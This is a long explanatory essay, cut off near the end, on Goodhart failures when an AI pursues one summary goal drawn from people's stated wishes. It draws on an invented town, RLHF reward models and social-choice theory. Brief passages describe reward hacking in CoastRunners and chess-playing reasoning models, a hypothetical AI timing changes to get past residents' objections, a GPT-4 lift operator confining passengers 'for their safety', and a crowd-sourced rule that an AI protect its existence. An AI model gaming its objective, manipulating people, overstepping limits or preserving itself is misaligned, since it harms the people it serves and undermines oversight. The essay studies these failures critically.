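# Goodhart failures in AI systems that pursue a common goal drawn from people's stated wishes

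## From many stated wishes to one goal: the failure in outline

A Goodhart failure occurs when someone works to raise a measure and the measure stops tracking what it stood for. The name comes from a remark about central banking, but the pattern also occurs in hospitals, schools and software. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that serves many people may reduce their stated wishes, or their institutions' declared policies, to a single goal and pursue that goal without doubting it. It can then score very well on the goal and still produce something those people do not want.

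In an invented town, the council asks 1,000 residents what they want from transport. Most complain about slow traffic and late buses, so the council publishes a policy that promises to deal with both, and gives the survey and the policy to an AI. The AI condenses them into "faster, more reliable journeys", and the council tells it to deliver that. Residents also care about quiet streets and about whether people who do not drive can get around, but few mentioned either in the survey. People who live on a quiet street rarely think of quiet as a transport matter, and the residents who cannot drive mostly wrote about bus times, like everyone else.

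The AI changes signals, timetables and road layouts. It opens residential streets to through traffic, which then moves faster. It drops bus stops with few passengers, including the one outside the sheltered housing, so that buses keep better time. It makes people on foot wait longer at crossings because crossings hold up vehicles. After two years, average journey time is down, punctuality is up, and the town has met every target in the policy, but most residents like the town less than they did before. The woman who used to catch the bus outside the sheltered housing now stays at home, which improves the average because it no longer includes her slow journeys.

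### The terms

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in a survey, a vote, a comparison or free text. A *declared policy* is an aim or rule that an institution has published, such as the council's transport policy, a party manifesto or a company's written rules for its AI. *True wants* are what people would judge good for themselves and those close to them if they saw the actual outcome, to the extent that there is a fact about this. There may not always be one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that even a single person rarely has one coherent scale of value, and that experiments find systematic inconsistencies in how people choose. A resident, for example, may have no settled view of a bypass until it is built near their home.

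*Aggregation* is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or statement. In the town, it produces the *summary goal*, the single simplified objective that the AI derives from many statements and then pursues. A summary goal is a *proxy*, a measure or objective that stands in for what matters. Quiet streets are an *unmentioned feature*, something people care about that the summary goal leaves out.

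*Optimisation pressure* is how widely and how hard a system searches for outcomes that score high on its objective. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a review of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, reduces most optimisation to searching a space of options for one that gets a high score from a given function. A system that compares ten million combinations of signals, routes and closures applies far more pressure than a council officer who compares three signal timings, and it will reach combinations that nobody had in mind when answering the survey.

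### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart first stated Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had recently begun to set monetary targets. Each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation, and then tried to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a blog, Goodhart concedes that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but was struck that the worst breakdowns came in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The law originally read "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and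 based it on only limited observation.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was restating Keith Hoskin, who had given the law nearly the same form a year earlier.

These wordings differ. Goodhart's describes what happens to a correlation when an authority relies on it, and the usual explanation is that people change their behaviour once the number counts. Strathern's covers any measure and offers no explanation. That breadth suits the AI case better, because nobody in the town is gaming anything. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between the intended goal and its proxy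 to collapse, with no reference to cheating. Only one of the four mechanisms they distinguish needs a second party with aims of its own. They add that the effect matters more as more power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they single out AI.

"Ceases to be a good measure" also leaves open how bad the results get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal, as happens in the town.

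### Reward models

Many language models are trained partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works much like the town's project. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed the modern version on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, now usually called a reward model, learned to predict their picks, and the system playing the game or steering the robot was trained to raise the predicted score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which a scoring rule is very hard to write by hand. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors,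 who wrote sample answers and then ranked the model's own. The usual reward model gives each answer a number r, and training fits the numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). That probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when A is two points ahead. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high r, less a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without the penalty, the model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better.

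A reward model expresses a summary goal as a number. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred them at about the same rate. Any case against summary goals has to account for this result, because a proxy under moderate optimization pressure can do people a lot of good. Newer methods drop the separate reward model, replace the human raters with an AI, or reward answers that a program can check, but each still trains on something that stands in for what people want.

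### The argument in six premises

The route from the survey to the unhappy town takes six premises.

1. Statements are partial evidence of what people want.
2. Combining many people's statements into one goal loses information.
3. The resulting summary omits things that people care about, or gets some of them wrong.
4. A strong search for high scores finds those gaps.
5. Certainty that the summary is right removes the reasons to stop, ask or hold back.
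6. Checks in the summary's own terms pass all the same.

If all six conditions hold, an AI can do exactly what people seemed to ask for and still leave them worse off by their own judgement, without triggering any warning.

It is easy to accept that people's stated wishes are incomplete, but it does not follow that their behaviour is a better guide. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human preferences AI should and should not absorb, describes a case where the stated preference is more reliable. When asked directly, people say they want AI to be factually correct. When they rate individual answers, however, they reward what feels right given their existing beliefs, and a model trained on those ratings picks up their misconceptions.

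*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) observes that RLHF merges differing preferences through an implicit voting rule and does not preserve their spread. If 600 residents want speed and 400 want calm, a single score can favour speed and leave no trace of the 400. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes much further, concluding that humanity's one common objective, to persist, works more as a limit on what to do than as a goal to pursue. It bases this on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no general method of combining individual rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem does not establish that conclusion, because it only rules out a method that behaves well for every possible set of rankings. A particular group of 1,000 residents could still have an aim in common.

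A common goal can omit or misstate what people want even when everyone agrees on it. In an online forum exchange, *Research Notes*, one participant proposed five goals for AI to secure on humanity's behalf: survival, self-determination, self-improvement, invention and growth. One reply objected that reducing a civilisation's values to a few items changes them. Another said that people agree on "self-improvement" only because each gives it a different meaning. These are arguments, not data, but the same problem arises in the town with the word "reliable", which means to a commuter that the 8:10 comes on time and to a passenger in a wheelchair that the ramp works.

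According to Maier and colleagues, when a proxy leaves out features that matter, strong optimisation will trade away arbitrarily large amounts of them for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. A system that minimises average journey time, for instance, can keep a whole street awake to save the last two seconds. Their examples include an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race, and reasoning models that, when told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software once they judged the position lost. They also argue that no one can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm, because finding it would require the goal that no one managed to write down.

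Doubt about the goal can interrupt this. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. They call the technique crude, and it made results worse on some tasks, but it gave the system a reason to consult someone. An AI that treats one goal as certain has no such reason, so it would not ask the council about the sheltered housing.

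*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study of English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69 per cent said they had been. Some hospitals had cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, left patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. People were gaming the target in the hospitals, which no one does in the town, but the official figures look fine in both places. The hospitals' shortfall came to light because someone surveyed patients separately.

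The conclusion needs all of the premises, and any one of them can fail separately. If the council's survey had asked about noise, the stated wishes would have covered it. An officer with the same slogan but only three signal timings to choose from would probably have pleased everybody. An AI unsure whether speed was the real goal might have asked before opening the first residential street, and a yearly question about whether people like living in the town would have caught the decline by the second year. In a real example of preventing this kind of failure, Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons throughout RLHF training kept their system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The premises about certainty and checks are the most vulnerable because they depend on how people choose to build and supervise the system.

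### Deception, misuse and misreading

Three other failures can leave a town looking much the same, and they call for different remedies.

An AI that deceives pursues one goal while appearing to pursue another. Demski and Garrabrant describe how this might arise inside a system when a search over a rich enough space turns up a component with its own aims, which has an incentive to appear to share the system's aims. The town's AI has no hidden aim. Its reports are accurate, and an inspector who could read its goal directly would find the phrase that the council approved. Maier and colleagues extend their version of the argument to AI that resists correction and escapes control, but they rely on an assumption that is not among the six premises: that capable agents tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goal.

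Misuse starts with the AI's owner. If the mayor holds shares in a road-building firm and tells the AI to favour new roads, the AI does what its owner wants at the residents' expense, and the remedy is law and oversight of the mayor. The council in the example acts in good faith throughout.

Plain misreading is the hardest of the three to tell apart from a Goodhart failure. Suppose the AI takes "journeys" to mean car journeys. The council notices that the buses are as late as ever and says that buses count too, which fixes the problem. Ouyang and colleagues report simple mistakes of this general kind in their trained models, which sometimes failed to follow an instruction or missed a false premise in it. With the summary goal, however, the AI has understood its instruction. When the council adds quiet to the goal, the streets become quiet, but the AI then sacrifices something else the goal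 doesn't mention, perhaps the street trees or the Saturday market that blocks the high street. The boundary is not sharp, because a single correction would also fix everything in a town whose residents cared about only one unmentioned thing. The council cannot know beforehand whether it governs a town like that.

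## What people say, what they choose and what they want

The word "preference" can mean three things. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from the person's choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer. An *informed preference* is what the person would prefer after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. Informed preferences come closest to what people truly want, but they can still be mistaken. For example, someone can study the plans for a bypass and approve of them, then hate the road once it opens.

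What a resident says, chooses and wants can all differ. A nurse in the town writes in the survey that she would like to travel to work by bus, but she drives every day. She has never considered cycling, because she believes the ride takes forty minutes along the main road. A canal path would get her there in eighteen, and after trying it for a week she would choose it over both the bus and the car. The council counts her as a bus supporter in its survey and as a driver in its traffic data, but has no data showing that she would prefer to cycle.

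### How a statement misses the want

People leave out what they take for granted. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, retells the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. Midas assumed that any listener would know he needed to eat, much as the people on the quiet street assumed that a transport plan would keep it quiet. A longer survey would help a little, but there is no obvious end to the list of things a transport plan could ruin.

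People also tend to ask for means when they care about ends. Suppose 200 residents write "more buses". A few of them like buses, but many more need to reach the hospital on the hill, which now takes two changes, and a bus is the only way they can imagine getting there. An AI that takes more buses as the goal can double the number on the high street, where they are cheapest to run, and leave the hospital as hard to reach as before. A council that knew why the residents wanted buses might instead have provided shared taxis for appointments or moved the blood-test clinic into town.

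Confusing means with ends can do much more harm than one would expect. Van Roy presents a result, from work with Marklund and Infanger, about a system that moves between three states. In the ordinary state it scores 0. After a long wait there it can reach a stepping stone, where each step scores −1, and from the stepping stone it can reach a prize, after which it returns to the ordinary state. The best plan is to keep going round for the prize. Now suppose that whoever writes the score sees that the stepping stone leads to the prize and gives it a small reward, a twentieth of the prize, instead of −1. If the prize is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, going round earns about 0.2 per step on the new score, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1. The system therefore stays there for ever, and its true score is −1 at every step, the worst result available. The theorem is that this happens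 for any fixed degree of mixing means with ends, however slight, once the prize is large enough and the wait long enough.

Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to get to a key. After training on people's choices between short clips, their system climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled. Van Roy's explanation is that people choose with the future in mind, so they favour a clip that ends nearer the key, and the learning method treated this as a preference for the ladder itself. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a method that values each clip by both what happens in it and how promising the situation is when it ends.

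The form of a question can rule out the true answer. If the survey offers only "more buses" and "wider roads", nobody can ask for a canal path. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim the same wild orange. They are rivals as long as the options are to divide it or fight over it, because neither option reveals that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Irrelevant details of the questioning can also change people's answers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites one experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and another in which the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values.

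Finally, people sometimes choose their answers for the effect they will have. A man whose bus runs five minutes late writes "twenty" because he thinks the council ignores small complaints. A committed driver calls for better buses, hoping other drivers will take them. The problem has already come up in writing rules for AI. In an exercise Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on how an AI should behave. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that unserious or harmful proposals got through the screening, including "The AI must protect its existence at all costs." They want such exercises to have some way of telling bad faith from a sincere but unpopular view, which is hard to do from the text alone.

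### Policies written to be agreed on

A declared policy has a different weakness from one person's survey answer, because several parties had to accept its wording. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *incompletely theorised agreement* for cases where people settle on a decision or a rule but leave the deeper reasons for it open. Councillors who disagree about what streets are for can still agree on a low speed limit outside the school. They can also agree on a principle without settling what it requires. For example, two parties might both vote for the town's policy of "good access to the centre for all" when one has parking in mind and the other has step-free pavements.

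He and colleagues give the usual explanation for vague wording. When a clause can bear several meanings, each drafter can read it as they prefer and is more willing to pass it. Open wording also leaves room for circumstances nobody foresaw. It is less clear that vagueness wins over the public. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) expected that it would, but found no such effect in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They asked simulated raters whether a proposal permits or prohibits each of a set of cases, and scored its ambiguity from 0, when the raters all agree, to 1, when they split evenly. They compared these scores with real votes in four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. Ambiguous proposals were no better at winning support from both main opinion groups. In a separate British experiment, more ambiguous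 statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, and made little difference to opponents.

That evidence is limited because the simulated raters' rankings matched those of real people only moderately (a correlation of 0.48) in the one field where the researchers checked, and because the people voting were not bargaining over the wording. Vague wording may still get a policy through a divided council even if it leaves voters unenthusiastic.

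Whoever carries out the policy has to choose one reading of it, and that may now be an AI. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe cases where a language model processes a term with several legitimate meanings and applies only one, bypassing the people who would normally debate its meaning. One harm they list is that a coalition breaks up because its members had relied on the term remaining ambiguous.

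Different models also interpret the same specification differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two reasonable values, and gathered answers from twelve leading models. They then gave three models the whole of OpenAI's published specification, which sets out how its models should behave, and asked them to judge whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the answers as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Any two of the judges agreed between 68 and 77 per cent of the time. The three together scored 0.42 on a standard measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

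In one request, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. As judges, o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. Both are sensible readings of a rule about being factual. Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult, so the judges would presumably agree more often on everyday ones.

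He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into plain rules, and asked five open-weight models whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 per cent. A single dissenter is enough to break unanimity, so five models that each strayed from a common reading at random one time in eight would disagree in nearly half of the conversations. Random straying at that rate cannot explain 85 per cent. When the researchers told the models how to read the rules, for instance narrowly or in light of their purpose, disagreement on the five most disputed rules generally fell.

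In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same written principles and asked which of two chatbot answers each principle favoured. Different models agreed 73 per cent of the time, but the same model agreed with itself only 81 per cent of the time, so most of the disagreement was inconsistency that a single model would show on its own rather than a real difference between models. Stronger models may be more consistent. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review that covers legal interpretation, reports that leading models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how a prompt frames the question, though they still sometimes give implausible answers.

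However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that if every model interpreted a contested rule in the same way, the agreement would merely hide the fact that someone had made a choice. If five models all interpreted "good access" as parking, the councillors who voted for pavements would still not get them.

### What behaviour can and cannot settle

The council could not work out what people want just by watching what they do instead of relying on what they say, even if an AI recorded every journey in the town. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by describing a person as a pair: a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into action and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs produce the same behaviour.

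The nurse may drive every day because she likes driving and acts rationally on that preference. She may hate driving but always do what she likes least. Or she may want nothing in particular and follow a fixed routine. More observation cannot show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same journeys.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the two absurd accounts. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Turning the sensible nurse into the perverse one takes little more than a minus sign in front of each, so the two programs are about equally long. The program for the nurse who wants nothing needs little more than a description of her behaviour. They conjecture that a realistic account is probably longer, because it has to include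 which biases she has and how strong each one is, and they support this with evidence about human bias.

To break the tie, researchers have to assume something they cannot learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The most common one in AI research, also built into the usual reward model, is that people pick the better option except for random mistakes. In its general form, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is how good the person expects c to be. Choices are random when β is zero and approach perfection as β grows. This assumption rules out the perverse nurse, but it handles systematic errors badly, because a mistake that someone makes every day looks like a preference.

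In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour a different assumption, *resource rationality*, which holds that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, habits save people the effort of planning, and a choice they made after long thought is better evidence of what they want than a hurried one. The nurse's morning drive would then be weak evidence of what she wants, and her choice of house would be much stronger evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely hard to put into practice.

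People infer one another's wishes every day, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that they share such assumptions. What people say also helps. If the nurse says "I drive, but I wish I didn't", it becomes less likely that she likes driving. But speaking is also behaviour, and believing her means assuming that she means what she says. Someone has to decide which kinds of mistake people make before the survey and the traffic counts can be used to correct each other.

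### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that an AI should not target preferences at all. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct that ranking from their reasons and values when a choice comes up. An AI that has the ranking without the reasons has little basis for predicting how they would judge something new. People may also be unable to rank some options. The paper's example is a person who can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that either option is better or that the two are equal, and a single score cannot represent that.

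Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that reward models measure people's preferences. A rater who picks the better of two answers is judging how well each follows the instructions, not what would be good for the rater, let alone for everyone. Preferences also change, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that a model keeps optimising for the ones recorded when its developers collected the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI to standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A good transport planner, for instance, consults a street's residents before opening it to traffic and doesn't cut off someone's only bus to save a few seconds.

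This is a strong case against treating one fixed score as the last word. It is a weaker case for giving up on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that a score can work in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, and planning a trip is one of their examples. (Replanning a whole town's streets is hardly that narrow.)

London and Mohseni's work suggests that one response to the harder cases, where preferences are unfinished, is to help people finish them. They prove that, under broad conditions, someone who pauses to refine their values before choosing can expect to do better. Suppose a resident rates "change the bus routes" and "leave them alone" at 5 each. On reflection, she may find that the first option covers two different plans, which she would rate 8 and 2. The average is still 5, but she can now ask for the plan she rates 8. The theorem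 supports asking residents better questions before pursuing their answers, but it is about people examining their own values, so it doesn't show that an AI can do this for them.

Someone has to write down the standards for a role and get the parties to agree to them. The result is another declared policy that, like the others, can be read in several ways, so an AI that follows it still has to work out what the negotiators meant.

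### The objection from good understanding

All this may seem to assume a rather stupid machine, since current language models are good at inferring what people leave unsaid. A resident who asks one how to get the council to run more buses may well be asked where they need to go. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that language models can use a principle as vague as "good for humanity", which is almost meaningless, to make more helpful and safer decisions. In one study, all five models tested leaned towards broad readings of rules over narrow ones. It seems unlikely that a system like that would take "faster, more reliable journeys" literally and send traffic down a quiet street.

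The answer depends on the difference between what a system can work out and what its designers have set it to pursue. The town's AI may predict with near certainty that people on the quiet street will hate the traffic. If it ranks plans by journey time, that prediction matters only where it affects journey time, for example because angry residents might block the road. The AI might then use its understanding of the residents to get the plan past them, by scheduling the change for August, when many of them are away.

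The objection holds where designers make the inferred wish part of the goal. Developers train chat assistants in roughly this way, so such an assistant uses the council's phrase as evidence of what the council wants. The omissions in a summary matter much less in this case, because the assistant can fill in many of them.

It fails where the summary itself is the goal, and people have ordinary reasons to build systems that way. Software that compares ten million combinations of signals and routes needs a formula to rank them. A language model that fully understands the town might write that formula and then play no further part. Institutions also have a reason to want literal obedience. An official who sets aside a published policy because of a personal theory about what residents really want has exceeded their authority, and a council can check journey times far more easily than an AI's guess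 about people's deeper wishes.

Even an AI that pursues the inferred wish can't infer a wish that people haven't formed. The nurse has no view on the canal path yet, and the council never decided what "good access" meant. A generous reading of a rule can also go wrong. In a conversation described by He and colleagues, GPT-4 played the operator of a lift, bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm. A passenger told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, it decided to keep them shut inside for their own safety.

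## When a common goal is not really common

People can want opposite results from a proposal they all support, which is the kind a council might feel safest acting on. Suppose the town's council asks about a park-and-ride, a large car park on the edge of town with a shuttle bus to the centre, and all 1,000 residents say yes. The shopkeepers want more visitors and expect the shuttle to bring them. People who live in the centre want fewer visitors and expect having to switch from car to bus to put them off. Visitor numbers cannot both rise and fall, so one group may well get the opposite of what it hoped for. An AI that sees only the 1,000 yes answers cannot tell that the two groups want opposite things.

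### Agreement for opposite reasons

This is *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), a paper that dates from 1997, Philippe Mongin used it to argue against the Pareto principle, one of the least disputed rules in economics. The principle holds that if every member of a society prefers one option to another, anyone judging on society's behalf should prefer it too.

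Mongin gives the example of a bridge between two countries. L is poor, with old crafts and simple farming that does little harm to the land. T, across the river, has grown rich quickly while harming its traditions and environment. An international organisation will build the bridge at no cost to L once L's people agree, and all of them do, for conflicting reasons. One group expects many goods, people and techniques to arrive from T, and hopes they will end a way of life it considers backward. The other group loves that way of life and thinks L is too small to interest T's businesses, so it expects the bridge only to make life a little more convenient for the poor. Mongin concludes that this unanimous wish carries no normative weight, and that the organisation should not use it to justify paying for the bridge.

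The argument has three premises.

1. Anyone who ranks one option above another on society's behalf must have reasons for doing so.
2. The fact that people prefer an option is not, taken alone, such a reason.
3. The judge may draw only on people's preferences and on their reasons for those preferences.

The second premise rules out bare preferences, so the judge can consider only people's reasons. In L, one reason is that the bridge will end the old way of life, and the other is that it won't. The judge would need a further principle to choose between them, which the third premise rules out. The judge therefore has no grounds for endorsing or opposing the common preference.

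The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Mongin defends it on the grounds that a preference may express only a taste, and a taste gains no authority when everybody shares it. People may also favour a bridge without having thought about how it will redirect trade. Someone who believes that people's wishes about their own country count simply because they are theirs will reject the premise, and the paper contains no compelling reason for them to accept it. The third premise is easier to give up, but doing so does not save the Pareto principle. A judge who is free to find out which group is right about T's businesses will decide on that basis, not on the basis that everyone said yes.

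This can happen even when everyone in L is rational. In the standard theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. If two people disagree about both the values and the probabilities, the disagreements can cancel out, so that both pick the same option. Mongin shows that such cases are common. If two people hold different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite order, they agree spuriously on infinitely many choices.

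Better forecasts would expose the false agreement in L, because one group would learn that it was wrong. Mongin also gives a version in which better forecasts would not help, because everyone already knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynicals" welcome the end of the old ways but dislike the comfort, since poor people who are better off may demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" want the comfort but regret losing the old ways. Each group thinks the good outweighs the bad, so both support the bridge, and Mongin again denies that their agreement binds anyone.

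This version is less convincing. People weigh the same facts differently in almost every bargain, and refusing the cynicals and the sentimentalists their bridge would leave both worse off by their own judgement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) observe in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that most people accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas a trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that at least one party is mistaken. They would instead count unanimity only if a single set of beliefs could justify the choice for everyone. The cynicals and the sentimentalists pass that test, but the shopkeepers and their neighbours in the centre fail it if each group cares only about visitor numbers.

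### Whether unanimity should bind anyway

Mongin's conclusion may look undemocratic. If political decisions get their legitimacy from the people, a unanimous decision should be as legitimate as a decision can be, and it seems presumptuous for an official, let alone an AI, to ask for people's reasons before accepting it.

Mongin answers that this defends a different principle. Citizens who vote are making a decision, and people often vote for something other than what they prefer. In a three-way race, a candidate could win every vote for tactical reasons, including the votes of people who thought that candidate the worst of the three. The winner would be legitimate under democratic principle, but the Pareto principle would not apply, because the voters never shared a preference. Mongin accepts that spurious agreement is probably a problem for democracy too, though not one that calls democracy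 into question.

On this view a referendum in L could authorise the bridge whatever the voters' reasons were, but it would authorise little else. If an AI condensed the result into "closer links with T" and pursued that, it might go on to a second bridge, a ferry and a trade treaty, and only the people who wanted the old way of life gone would approve. An AI pursuing a summary goal will always look for further ways to advance it, but which further steps people would want depends on their reasons for the first one. Likewise, a unanimous yes in the town is a fair mandate for one car park but not for maximising the use of park-and-ride, because the two groups would disagree about a second car park as soon as they had seen the effects of the first.

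### Narrower rules for respecting agreement

Economists have tried to restrict the Pareto principle to genuine agreement. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. If a man thinks his chance of winning is p, the duel is worth p − 5(1 − p) to him, which is positive only when p is above five in six (about 83 per cent). Each man puts his own chance at 85 per cent or more, so both prefer to fight, although they cannot both be right about their chances. The ordinary Pareto principle then requires society to prefer the duel as well.

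Their restricted principle applies only to options whose outcomes everyone gives the same probabilities. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society should be too. They prove that this holds exactly when society's values are a weighted sum of its members' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, and each man 85 per cent sure he will win, society gives each an even chance. Either result is worth (1 − 5)/2, or −2, so society ranks the duel below calling it off. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that the men's agreement is no argument for the duel, not that someone should stop it. Earlier theorems had shown that a rational judge who respects every unanimous preference, including spurious ones, must in general adopt one person's beliefs or tastes. The three worried that a government might treat such results as permission to ignore minorities.

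Averaging beliefs also has a weakness, which Mongin had already shown with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. A judge then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (none or two) or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the judge can work out that both drew white and the number is even, but an average of their beliefs would give odd. The problem disappears if the two hear each other's answers before the judge asks again, which is an argument for letting residents talk to one another before a survey.

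Agreement about probabilities does not guarantee genuine agreement either. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider people who find a range of probabilities plausible and call one option at least as good as another only if that holds at every probability in the range. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, are comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70. In the other, it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the probability of the state that favours Ann is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 the reform is worth 10 to Ann, so she will not say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob will not say so either, because at 0.2 the reform is worth 10 to him.

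They appear to agree, but each has picked the end of the range of probabilities that suits them. If their interests count equally, the reform is worth −20 whatever the probability, so society should keep the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society that always respects this kind of agreement must usually ignore everyone's tastes except one person's.

Their remedy is to respect such agreements only when the people involved want the same outcomes. Suppose the reform gives both Ann and Bob 30 in one state and −70 in the other, so that it is at least as good as the status quo only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann thinks that probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither can conclude that the reform is at least as good. Society should not conclude this either, as it would if it adopted Ann's most hopeful figure of 0.8.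 To avoid this in every case, society has to keep a range of beliefs. For each combination of plausible beliefs, one from each member, that range must include some weighted average of them. An AI that settled on one forecast of what a policy would do would break this rule.

Each of these rules requires separate information about what people believe and what they value. A survey that records only "yes" or "no" does not provide this, so an AI that works from its results cannot apply any of them.

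### What a learned score does with disagreement

Most groups do not even appear to agree, so someone has to decide whose preferences prevail. When a reward model learns from many people's comparisons, the training method determines this without anyone having to think about it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns when people's answers depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the model. The most obvious example is who is answering. In the paper's illustration, a company uses customers' feedback to train a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Some of the questions ask whether users want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather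 read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a slight annoyance, but poorer students lose information they rely on to see how they could afford college.

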